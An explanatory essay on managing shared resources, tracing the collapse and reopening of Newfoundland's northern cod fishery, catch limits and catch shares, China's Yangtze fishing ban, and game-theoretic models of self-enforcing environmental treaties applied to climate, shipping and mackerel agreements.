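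Catch limits began in 1973, but they were too high to restrain the fleets. In 1974 the limit was 657,000 tonnes, and they caught 372,000.

On 1 January 1977 Canada claimed control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Only 3 to 5 per cent of the cod were usually outside that line, so one government now controlled nearly all of them. From 1984 its stated aim was to let boats take about 16 per cent of the fishable stock each year, which should have allowed the cod to recover. The catch limit rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in the mid-1980s, and a government task force expected it to reach 400,000 by 1987. The number of registered inshore fishers in the province rose from 14,000 in 1975 to 34,000 in 1980.

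Emery gives these catches and limits, in thousands of tonnes:

| | Inshore catch (small boats) | Offshore catch (trawlers) | Total catch | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 | 230 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 251 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 269 | 266 |
| 1989 | 103 | 151 | 253 | 235 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 190 |

In July 1992 the government closed the fishery. In 1988 scientists had estimated about 400,000 tonnes of spawning fish, but by 1992 they could find at most 110,000.

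### What the government didn't know

For most of the 1980s, the government's scientific advisers greatly overestimated the number of cod. In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, Walters and Maguire (1996) attribute this partly to the risky practice of judging a stock by how much commercial boats catch for a given effort.

In the example fishery, a boat lands 5 tonnes a day when the sea holds 50,000 tonnes. Suppose the fleet then buys better sonar and bigger engines, which double the share of the stock that each boat catches in a day, while the stock halves to 25,000 tonnes. The boat still lands 5 tonnes a day, so a scientist who judges the stock by daily landings sees no change. If the government now allows a catch of 16 per cent of the 50,000 tonnes it believes are there, the boats take 8,000 tonnes. A stock of 50,000 tonnes would grow by 10,000 a year, more than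 enough to replace the catch. A stock of 25,000 grows by only 7,500, so the permitted catch shrinks it further.

It is uncertain how much of the cod's collapse this explains. Shelton (2005) cautioned in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* that researchers had not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data.

Small-boat crews, whose catch fell by more than a third between 1982 and 1986, rightly questioned the official estimates while the trawlers offshore were still doing well. Ostrom thought outside officials would lack this kind of local knowledge. But it wasn't a reliable guide either, since the inshore catch was back at its 1982 level in 1990, two years before the closure.

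### What the government knew and did anyway

In January 1989 the scientists corrected themselves and advised that meeting the government's own target would require a catch limit of about 125,000 tonnes. The minister set the limit at 235,000 tonnes to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". If 125,000 tonnes was 16 per cent of the fishable stock, 235,000 was about 30 per cent.

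An independent panel under Leslie Harris then reviewed the science and in March 1990 called for an immediate cut in fishing. The minister accepted the panel's principles but refused to lower that year's limit further because of the hardship a cut would cause. The limit fell to 190,000 tonnes for 1991 and to 120,000 in February 1992. That June, an international group of scientists suggested lowering it to 50,000.

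This is close to what the first view in this debate predicts. The fishery supported about 31,000 jobs, nine in ten of them in Newfoundland and Labrador. A deep cut in the catch would have destroyed many of those jobs at once, while the cod would have taken years to recover. The government had the power to make the fishers wait, but it answered to them and was no more willing to wait than they were.

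The division of powers made matters worse. The Harris panel pointed out that the federal government managed the fish, while the province licensed the processing plants and influenced which boats fishers could buy. Every new plant or boat then became a reason to allow a bigger catch.

Politics also affected the science. *Unnatural Disaster* (Brubaker, 2000) quotes an allegation from a 1992 internal report, based on interviews with the fisheries department's scientists, that information about the cod had been "gruesomely mangled and corrupted to meet political ends". In 1995 the department reprimanded one of its best-known scientists, Ransom Myers, for telling a newspaper that overfishing alone had caused the cod's collapse.

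Brubaker concludes that the wrong people were in charge. She argues that fishers, companies and communities with exclusive and permanent rights to the cod would have had a financial reason to conserve them. That depends heavily on how patient they were, because cod multiply slowly. Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021), in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, assumed a growth rate between 0.095 and 0.3 for small stocks. Under Clark's formula for fishing that costs nothing, an owner with a discount rate of 10 per cent would keep a third of the unfished stock if the growth rate were 0.3, but would sell every fish if it were 0.095. Fishing costs would make a real owner more careful, but Brubaker's owners could also have run the cod down.

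### Who broke the rules

Cheating mattered less than one might expect. Reported Canadian catches never exceeded the limit, but the limit itself was too high. The parliamentary committee does list misreporting and the dumping of small fish at sea among the causes, and neither would show up in the reported figures.

The clearest failure of enforcement was outside the 200-mile line, where Canada had no authority. European Community boats reported catching about 24,000 tonnes there in 1991, and Canada estimated from surveillance that they caught about 42,000. The catch was a serious loss from a shrinking stock, but much less than the 110,000 tonnes by which the minister had exceeded the scientific advice in 1989.

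### Fishing or the cold?

The government at first blamed nature, especially unusually cold water. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman disputed this. If cold had killed young cod, fewer should have joined the stock, but they found no such drop in six collapsed Canadian stocks and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a fall of 20 per cent.

In the department's current model, natural causes account for more of the collapse. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), deaths from causes other than fishing peak around 1992 to 1994, at a rate that would kill about nine in ten adult cod within a year. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Models of this kind can count unreported catches as natural deaths, although this one is designed to allow for them.

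The two accounts are compatible. By the department's own estimates, fishing killed more adult cod than everything else combined for decades before the collapse, so the stock had few fish to spare when a cold spell or a shortage of food hit. A cautious catch limit would have left more fish to survive the cold or the shortage.

### Thirty-two years of waiting

The closure was supposed to last two years. The government paid about 19,000 fishers and plant workers between $225 and $406 a week, and offered retraining and early retirement. Other fisheries in Atlantic Canada closed soon afterwards, and Brubaker estimates that 40,000 people lost work across the region.

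In 1998 the government let small boats back in with a limit of 3,000 tonnes, and later raised it. By 2003 the spawning stock in the main inshore area had fallen from 22,000 tonnes to 7,000, and the government closed the fishery again. Fishers told the parliamentary committee in 2005 that the bays were full of cod. One guessed the total at 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes, about three times the official estimate. The committee was sympathetic but couldn't get a dependable figure from anybody.

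The committee also looked at Norway, where the Barents Sea cod stock declined in the late 1980s. Despite protests from fishers, the government sharply cut the catch limit as soon as its scientists warned of the problem, and the stock recovered. Norway is a democracy too, so elections alone don't explain what Canada did.

Canada ended the moratorium in June 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, although the number of cod had barely changed for eight years. The department calls a stock "critical" if it has less than 40 per cent of the spawning fish that would give the largest sustainable catch, and "healthy" above 80 per cent. Its scientists had revised the model and lowered the critical threshold, so the cod no longer counted as critical.

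Even so, officials advised the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, to keep the moratorium and allow a catch of 13,000 tonnes, according to court documents described in FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024). FFAW-Unifor is the fishers' union and was suing the government at the time. The trade press reported the same advice. A political adviser wrote that reopening would be "politically a victory", and the province's six governing-party MPs wanted as much as 20,000 tonnes, according to SeafoodSource's *FFAW blames Canadian government for shortened cod season amid reopening dispute*. Unlike in 1989, the government had no crisis to excuse its decision.

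The department estimates that the spawning stock has since grown, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, and that there is a 70 per cent chance it is now in the healthy zone. Capelin have become more plentiful and fewer cod are dying of natural causes. The catch limit rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

The department's scientists describe weak points in their estimate. Fewer of the tags they had attached to cod were coming back than expected, and the model became stable only after they left out the tag data since 2020. The 2025 survey was incomplete. Their estimate of the ideal stock has also fallen over time, so the cod's status has improved by more than the number of fish would justify. By the current standard, a stock is healthy at about 475,000 tonnes of spawning fish, while Emery put the spawning stock of the early 1960s at 1.6 million tonnes.

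The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had asked the government to hold all catches at the previous year's level of about 43,000 tonnes. It expects catches to rise by about 55 per cent instead, including a recreational catch that nobody measures properly. The department's projection closest to that level, for 64,000 tonnes a year, gives a 44 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 36 per cent at 43,000 tonnes. The government is taking a risk, but a far smaller one than in 1989, because boats would take roughly an eighth of the spawning stock.

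The union that sued over the 2024 catch limit of 18,000 tonnes was pleased with a limit of 59,000, and its president called the increase "very sustainable" in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). The stock had grown by then. But much of the 2024 dispute was about how the catch was divided, since the government had broken a promise to give the first 115,000 tonnes to small boats and Indigenous groups. The offshore fleet got 6 per cent of the limit in 2024 and gets 19 per cent now.

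The same department manages the cod off Newfoundland's south coast. In November 2026 that stock was at its lowest level on record, according to *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026).

### Binding the minister to the scientists

An American minister could not lawfully do what Canada's did in 1989. The Magnuson–Stevens Act of 1976 leaves most fishing rules in federal waters to regional councils whose members include fishers. Amendments in 1996 required the councils to rebuild overfished stocks, within ten years if the biology allows. Amendments in 2006 required annual catch limits for nearly every stock and barred the councils from setting them above the level their scientific advisers recommend.

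In its annual report for 2023, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) counted 50 stocks rebuilt since 2000. Another 47 were overfished, meaning that too few fish were left, which was 18 per cent of the stocks whose size NOAA could judge. Boats were still catching 21 stocks too fast. FAO's worldwide figure of 37.6 per cent overfished is not directly comparable, because American officials usually call a stock overfished only when it has fallen below half its ideal size. *Reopening northern cod fishery repeats past mistakes*, by the campaign group Oceana Canada, credits the American law with 50 per cent more revenue, on average, from the rebuilt stocks.

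Fishing communities suffered losses before this recovery came. On the West Coast, the government declared the bottom-fish fishery an economic disaster in 2000 and closed large areas of sea to protect a few slow-growing rockfish. Nine of the ten stocks there that officials had listed as overfished had recovered by about 2019, but many of the boats that left the fishery in the meantime did not return.

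New England has had the hardship with less of the recovery. In 2013 its council cut the limit for Gulf of Maine cod by 77 per cent, after the government had declared a fishery disaster there too. A 2008 assessment had made the stock look healthy, but one three years later found far fewer fish. The cod are still depleted, partly because the gulf has warmed quickly. The law makes politicians follow the scientists, so it would have stopped Canada's minister from overriding scientific advice in 1989, but it would not have corrected the scientists' own mistakes in the years before.

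The US system of catch limits also relies on the government to keep paying for the science. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut back rules that burden commercial fishing. He also opened part of a protected area in the Pacific to fishing boats, but a federal judge blocked that opening in August. In February 2026 he opened a protected area in the Atlantic. NOAA lost hundreds of staff in 2025. None of these steps repealed the rule that catch limits must follow scientific advice. But that advice gets worse when a council's scientists have fewer surveys, even if the law stays the same.

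### Ending the race for fish

Even a sound limit on the total catch can leave fishers in a dilemma over who gets the fish. Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes, and each can catch 10 tonnes a day. The season lasts ten days and each boat lands 100 tonnes. An engine that doubles a boat's daily catch costs as much as 40 tonnes of fish. If one boat buys it, the fleet reaches the limit in about nine days, and that boat lands 182 tonnes, or 142 after paying for the engine. If the other nine have already bought it, the last boat gets 53 tonnes without the engine, or 60 with it after paying for it. Buying is better either way, so all ten buy, the season shrinks to five days, and each boat ends up with 60 tonnes after paying for the engine instead of 100.

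By the early 1990s, boats off Alaska were catching most of a year's halibut in two or three one-day fishing openings. Crews went out in dangerous weather, and most of the fish had to be frozen because it all arrived at once.

A catch share gives each boat a fixed part of the catch limit, which the boat can often sell. If each of the ten boats owns the right to 100 tonnes, a faster engine costs 40 and brings in no extra fish. After Alaska introduced shares in 1995, the halibut season lasted about eight months.

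Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith tested whether Alaska was typical in *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017). They matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted shares with similar ones that had not, and compared each pair before and after the change. Fishing seasons became longer with shares. The matching makes this good evidence that shares slow the race, though it doesn't show that they leave more fish in the sea.

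In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham studied catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, about 27 per cent of the fisheries without catch shares had collapsed, compared with roughly half that proportion of the 121 that had them. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted shares from 1970, only about 9 per cent would have collapsed.

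This makes sense because somebody who owns a tenth of every future catch gains a tenth of any growth in the stock, and so has some reason to support a lower limit now. But the study measured catches, which can fall for reasons other than a shortage of fish. Shares also nearly always come with a firm limit on the total catch, which may explain most of the effect. Timothy Essington compared North American fisheries in 2010 and found that shares made catches and stocks steadier from year to year but didn't make the stocks larger on average.

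The strongest objections are about who receives the shares. Governments have usually given them free to boat owners, in proportion to past catches. This rewards the people who fished hardest, while deckhands get no shares and anyone who starts fishing later has to buy or rent one. Owners with several boats then combine their shares on a few of them. When Alaska's Bering Sea crab fishery adopted shares in 2005, about two-thirds of the boats dropped out in the first season, and their crews lost the work. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had violated two fishermen's right to equal treatment, because its system gave the original owners a lasting privilege over a public resource.

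Economists would answer that a smaller fleet is the goal, because sending ten fast boats after five days' worth of fish is wasteful. A smaller fleet does lower total costs, but the savings go to whoever holds the shares. A government could auction the shares, or reserve some for villages, as Alaska does in part, and still end the race to catch fish.

### Does management work in general?

Ray Hilborn and colleagues compared estimates for fish stocks across much of the world in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020). The stocks that scientists assess regularly make up about half of the reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the size that managers aim for. Regions with little management had about half as many fish, relative to that target, and boats there fished three times as hard. Stocks did better where countries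 did more to survey them, set limits and enforce the rules.

Most countries that manage fish intensively are also rich. They can afford patrol boats, and their fishers have other ways to earn a living. Still, in many of them overfishing fell after governments tightened the rules, and wealth alone would not explain the timing.

The estimates may be too optimistic. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), by Graham Edgar and colleagues, compared scientists' original estimates for 230 fisheries with later assessments. The original estimates tended to be too high for overfished stocks, and some reported recoveries had not happened. Canada's error in the 1980s was therefore a common one, and it is most likely with overfished stocks, where it does the most harm.

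Government management and self-governance are also less separate than the argument between Hobbes and Ostrom suggests. In *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (2011), Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo studied 130 fisheries that governments and fishers manage together. They scored each fishery on its results and on features that might explain them. Strong local leaders mattered most, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, a close-knit community, and areas closed to fishing, while formal enforcement mattered less.

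That order is consistent with Ostrom's work, since her design principles overlap with several of these features. But people may judge a leader strong because the fishery succeeded, and the scores came from published accounts, which probably overrepresent successes. All 130 fisheries had some government involvement, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

### Ten years without fishing on the Yangtze

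In January 2021 China went further than limiting fishing and began a ten-year ban on commercial fishing in the main channel of the Yangtze, its largest tributaries and the two big lakes connected to it. The yearly catch had fallen from over 400,000 tonnes in the 1950s to under 100,000. The baiji, a river dolphin, and the Chinese paddlefish had probably died out.

A comparison published in *Science* in 2026 found that the total weight of fish in the Yangtze more than doubled in the first three years of the ban, and the number of species rose. The official count of Yangtze finless porpoises, which eat fish, went from 1,012 in 2017 to 1,249 in 2022. The fish increased so soon after the ban began that it is very likely part of the reason. However, officials also cracked down on sand dredging and pollution in the same years, and there is no comparable river to show what would have happened without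 the ban. For some species, ending fishing is not enough. Dams block the Chinese sturgeon from most of its old spawning grounds, and researchers have found no sign that it has bred in the wild since 2017.

About 231,000 fishers had to give up their boats. The government paid them for boats and nets, offered training and pensions, and hired some of them to patrol the river. Officials report that nearly everyone who could work and wanted to has found a job, but that figure doesn't measure what the jobs pay. Many of the fishers were over fifty and had little schooling, and families who had lived on their boats had no farmland to support them. Compensation varied between local governments. The fishers had no vote on the ban, and police still have to deal with many poachers.

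Writers who favour eco-authoritarian rule could fairly cite the Yangtze as a success, since a government that faces no elections imposed a ten-year closure and kept to it. But the closure was unusually easy for the country to bear, because most of China's freshwater fish come from farms and hardly anyone but the fishers noticed the loss. The same government also built the dams that block the sturgeon. Democracies can also keep a fishery closed through several elections, as Canada did in Newfoundland, although it acted only when there was almost nothing left to catch.

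## Can states create an authority over themselves?

Canada and China could close their fisheries because fishers have to obey the government. Nobody can give Canada or China a similar order. An authority over states exists only if states set one up, and a state that joins can usually leave. Economists have therefore asked which treaties countries would keep to when nobody can make them.

### A treaty that nobody enforces

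The economist Scott Barrett gave the best-known answer in "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994). A treaty enforces itself if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett asked how many members such a treaty could have.

Suppose the world has 190 identical countries. Each can make one cut in emissions, which costs it 1 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. A country that cuts alone ends up with 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so without a treaty nobody cuts. If all 190 cut, each gains 0.3 × 190 − 1 = 56.

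Suppose some countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. If *k* members cut, each gets 0.3*k* − 1. Three members would lose 0.1 each by cutting, so they wouldn't cut.

| Countries in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (they make no cuts) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 190 | 56 | – |

A treaty among four countries holds because if one member leaves, the other three stop cutting, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.2. But a fifth country won't join, because it gets 1.2 outside the treaty and only 0.5 inside. The treaty gives the world a total of 224, about 2 per cent of the 10,640 that full cooperation would bring.

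All 190 countries could sign an agreement and threaten to stop cutting if anyone left, but the threat would not be credible. A country that believed it would stay, because 56 is better than nothing. If one country left anyway, the other 189 would each get 55.7 by continuing to cut and nothing by carrying out the threat. They would continue, and the country that left would get 56.7.

Larger treaties are possible when there is less to gain. If each cut brought every country only 0.01, a treaty would need 101 members to be worth having, and it would hold at that size. But even full cooperation would then give each country only 0.9. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members only when it improves little on what countries would do without it.

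Real countries differ in size and wealth, and they deal with one another on many subjects at once. The model leaves this out, so it does not reliably predict exactly how many countries will join a treaty. It still explains why many signatures are weak evidence that a treaty changes anything.

### Making outsiders pay

A treaty's members can change this calculation by penalising the countries outside it. If outsiders lose *p* through tariffs, the fifth country gets 1.2 − *p* by staying out and 0.5 by joining, so it joins if *p* is greater than 0.7. The threshold is the same however many countries have already joined, because joining always costs a country 1 and brings it 0.3 from its own cut, a net loss of 0.7.

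The economist William Nordhaus proposed such an arrangement in "Climate Clubs" (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they imported from non-members. In his simulations, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to hold together a large club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but holding one together at $100 was much harder.

The club is hard to start because a few members' tariffs usually do little harm to outsiders. Suppose an outsider loses 0.01 from each member's tariffs. When the club has four members, an outsider loses 0.04, which is too little to make it join. Joining becomes worthwhile only after 71 countries have joined, and from then on every remaining country wants to join. A few very large economies could make joining worthwhile by themselves, because losing access to their markets would hurt outsiders more.

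Members also have to be willing to impose the penalty, which raises prices for their own consumers. Nordhaus thought they would be, because a large economy can gain slightly from a low tariff. But the countries that pay the tariff can retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to stop them, which would itself need a treaty.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, had a penalty of this kind. Its members agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They also agreed to stop trading in these chemicals with countries that didn't join. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals has almost ended.

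The trade ban was only part of the reason. The American government had calculated that the United States would gain far more than it spent on replacing CFCs even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. In Barrett's model, if a substitute lowers the cost of a cut from 1 to 0.2, each country gains 0.1 by cutting alone, so free riding disappears.

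China and India stayed out at first, then joined in the early 1990s after rich countries agreed to a fund that would pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching. The threat, the money and the substitutes all came within a few years, so it is impossible to say how much any one of them would have achieved alone.

The protocol also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. China tightened its inspections, and emissions fell again without the other members needing to cut off trade.

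Carbon emissions are harder to cut than CFCs because whole economies run on fossil fuels, while only a few companies made CFCs. Cheap solar panels and batteries are starting to replace coal and oil for some uses, as substitutes replaced CFCs, but there is still no cheap replacement for fossil fuels in steelmaking, cement production and long-distance shipping.

### Paris, where nobody pays for leaving

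Nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement, which has no penalties. Its compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Countries have no legal duty to reach the targets they set themselves, so joining commits them to little, as Barrett's model predicts for such a broad treaty.

Written penalties would not have been enough. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall later, with 30 per cent added. Canada was heading far over its limit, so in December 2011 it announced that it was leaving, and it never made up the shortfall.

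The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the agreement was adopted. The remaining members can criticise the United States for leaving the agreement, but the agreement gives them no way to penalise it.

The 2026 climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late. Countries settled 36 agenda items, including climate finance and help with adapting to a warmer world, but could not agree on the overall political deal, the Antalya Pact (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). They also failed to agree on the work programme for cutting emissions, which goes back on the agenda next year.

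Observers disagree about who was to blame. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) emphasises the lack of clear references in the draft. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and say many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses.

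Both sides could block the pact because the conference decides by consensus. Consensus protects small countries from larger ones, but it also limits a text to what its least willing supporter will accept.

### The European Union

The European Union (EU) is the closest states have come to creating an authority over themselves. Its emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps emissions from power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, shipping. A company must hand over an allowance for each tonne it emits. If it doesn't, it pays a fine of at least €100 a tonne and still owes the allowance.

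At first each government decided how many allowances its own companies would get, subject to the European Commission's approval. Together they gave out more than the companies needed, and by the end of 2007 an allowance was nearly worthless. In 2013 the EU replaced the national caps with a single one that shrinks every year. By 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about half their 2005 level, though cheaper renewable energy and the closure of some factories also contributed to the fall.

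The EU can also punish governments. In 2005 its Court of Justice fined France €20 million, plus almost €58 million for every further six months it failed to comply, because France had let its fishers land undersized fish for years. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to stop digging coal at the Turów mine, near the Czech border, while it heard a complaint from the Czech government. Poland refused, so the court fined it €500,000 a day. When Poland wouldn't pay, the Commission deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds. The mine stayed open throughout. The EU could collect the fine, which few international bodies can do, but it could not send anyone to close the mine.

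Members put up with this because the EU gives them much more than climate policy. In terms of Barrett's model, a country that left would lose far more than 0.7, because it would give up its free access to the European market. Britain left anyway in 2020. Few other groups of states have so much to lose by splitting up, and the EU took decades to reach that point.

The EU has also begun to charge for carbon emitted abroad. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity have owed a border charge based on the emissions from making them. The charge starts small and is due to reach its full level in 2034, when it should match what European producers pay. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

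The border charge is weaker than Nordhaus's tariff. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year, 4 million of them from making steel for Europe. The charge gives its government a good reason to tax those 4 million tonnes, because it then keeps the money, but no reason to tax the other 96 million. Some countries outside the EU have still responded. In May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to work towards linking their carbon markets, which would exempt British exporters from the charge. Many developing countries object to the charge as a trade barrier, and Chatterjee and Kung list it among those countries' grievances at Antalya.

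### A carbon price for ships

Ships emit nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, much of it outside any country's waters. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, can adopt pollution rules by a two-thirds vote, which the Paris conferences cannot do. The rules take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, object in time. Port officials can detain ships that break the rules, including ships from countries that never signed the treaty.

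In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with many abstentions. It would have required ships to use steadily cleaner fuel from 2028. Ships that missed the targets would have had to buy "remedial units" at up to $380 per tonne of excess emissions, and the money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

Before the formal vote to adopt the framework, due that October, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the vote for a year, and the proposal passed by 57 votes to 49.

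This was a climate club in reverse, with the threat aimed at countries that joined. If outsiders face a penalty of 1, a country is 0.3 better off joining than staying out. A powerful state that opposes the treaty can cancel that advantage by threatening joiners with a loss of more than 0.3.

The framework still had wide support a year later. It came through talks in September 2026 "largely intact", according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. At the December meeting in London, most countries backed its main features but a handful prevented progress, as the World Resources Institute (2026) reported in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*. The meeting ended on 4 December without a vote. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity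 would make it harder to write guidelines and check fuels later, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*.

Delegates instead approved the outline of a compromise, which will be the basis for talks in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the framework's two sets of targets, one basic and one stricter, with a single set that would split into two at an unspecified date. The targets themselves are blank. Shipowners who miss them could invest in clean shipping projects, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind that idea. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

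Tonga's delegation called the outline "simply delaying the major fights". It may be right, because the countries that blocked the framework have learned that blocking works. The island states had already given up their original demand for a flat charge on all emissions. But Dominguez also had a point, because a rule that the United States and the big oil exporters refuse to apply in their ports would be easier for shipowners to avoid.

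### Sharing the mackerel

Climate treaties involve so many disagreements that it is hard to tell which matters most. The north-east Atlantic mackerel fishery is a simpler case. The fish swim through the waters of six "coastal states": the EU (which negotiates as one), Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. Russian boats catch them too, mostly in international waters.

All six coastal states ask the same scientists how much they can safely catch. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) publishes its advice every autumn. The states then set their own quotas, which add up to more than the advice. The figures up to 2025 come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), in thousands of tonnes:

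| | Advised maximum | Sum of separate quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) |
| 2026 | 174 | about 390 | about 400 (forecast) |

Since 2010, catches have averaged 39 per cent above the advice. Yet from 2019 to 2024 the total catch was below the sum of the quotas every year, so the overfishing was nearly all legal. Each government has a working authority over its own boats, but the problem is that several governments set quotas for the same fish.

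Free riding explains part of this. Suppose each extra tonne caught now reduces the fleets' later catches by three tonnes in total, because the fish would have grown and bred. If Britain, with about 31 per cent of the fishery, catches the extra tonne, it gains a tonne now and loses 0.92 of a tonne later. Iceland, with about 10 per cent, would lose only 0.3. Both gain by overfishing, although the fleets as a group lose two tonnes for each extra tonne caught.

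The other part is a dispute over shares, which worsened as the mackerel spread north and west. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,000 in 2011 as the fish moved into its waters. Greenland's rose from almost nothing in 2011 to 79,000 tonnes in 2014. Countries with long-established fleets want shares based on past catches, while countries where the fish now spend more of their time want shares based on where the fish are. A country that limits its catch also weakens its claim, because that claim rests partly on its recent catches.

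EU member states rarely argue over their shares of the mackerel catch. Since 1983 they have divided most EU quotas by fixed percentages, so Ireland and the Netherlands don't renegotiate theirs every autumn. Many fishers dislike their country's percentage, but the EU can enforce it. When Britain left the EU, it became another rival claimant. An agreement between the EU, Norway and the Faroes ran out at the end of 2020, and Norway's mackerel catch rose from 212,000 tonnes that year to 271,000 in 2021.

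### A deal for four out of six

In 2025 ICES estimated that the spawning stock had fallen to 2.74 million tonnes, below the limit of 3.07 million under which the stock may fail to produce enough young. It advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 77 per cent less than the expected catch for 2025. With that cut, the stock had only an even chance of getting back above the limit by 2027.

The EU asked the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters there, to follow the advice, and most of them refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*. On 15 December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes made their own arrangement, which extended a three-way deal that IceNews reported in *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands,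 UK* (2024). The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gives these shares, after swaps between the four:

| | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Britain | 30.55% |
| Norway | 26.40% |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% |
| Iceland | 10.50% |
| Left for the EU, Greenland and everyone else | 20.55% |

The arrangement runs to the end of 2028, and after that a party has to give a year's notice before leaving.

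So the four set a total above the advice as well as fixing their own shares. The higher number was in the ICES report, as the result of the usual formula, which reduces fishing in proportion to how far the stock has fallen short. According to PelAC (2026), an advisory council on which the fishing industry sits, the official advice was lower because ICES had assumed that young fish would be as scarce as in the years since 2017, rather than slightly more plentiful, as in the period since 2014. ICES put the risk that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027 at 50 per cent with the advised catch, 57 per cent with 299,010 tonnes, and 39 per cent with no fishing.

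In a letter to that council, the European Commission (2026) complained that Britain and Norway had given themselves much higher shares than in 2020 and now expected the EU to accept less than its historical share. The EU had wanted everyone to accept the lower limit, but it then adopted the same total of 299,010 tonnes to avoid putting its own fishers at a disadvantage.

The coastal states' quotas for 2026 added up to about 323,000 tonnes, or 108 per cent of the total. Since the four had claimed 79.45 per cent, the EU and Greenland must have taken about 28.5 per cent between them, though only 20.55 per cent was left. Russia set a further quota of 67,548 tonnes.

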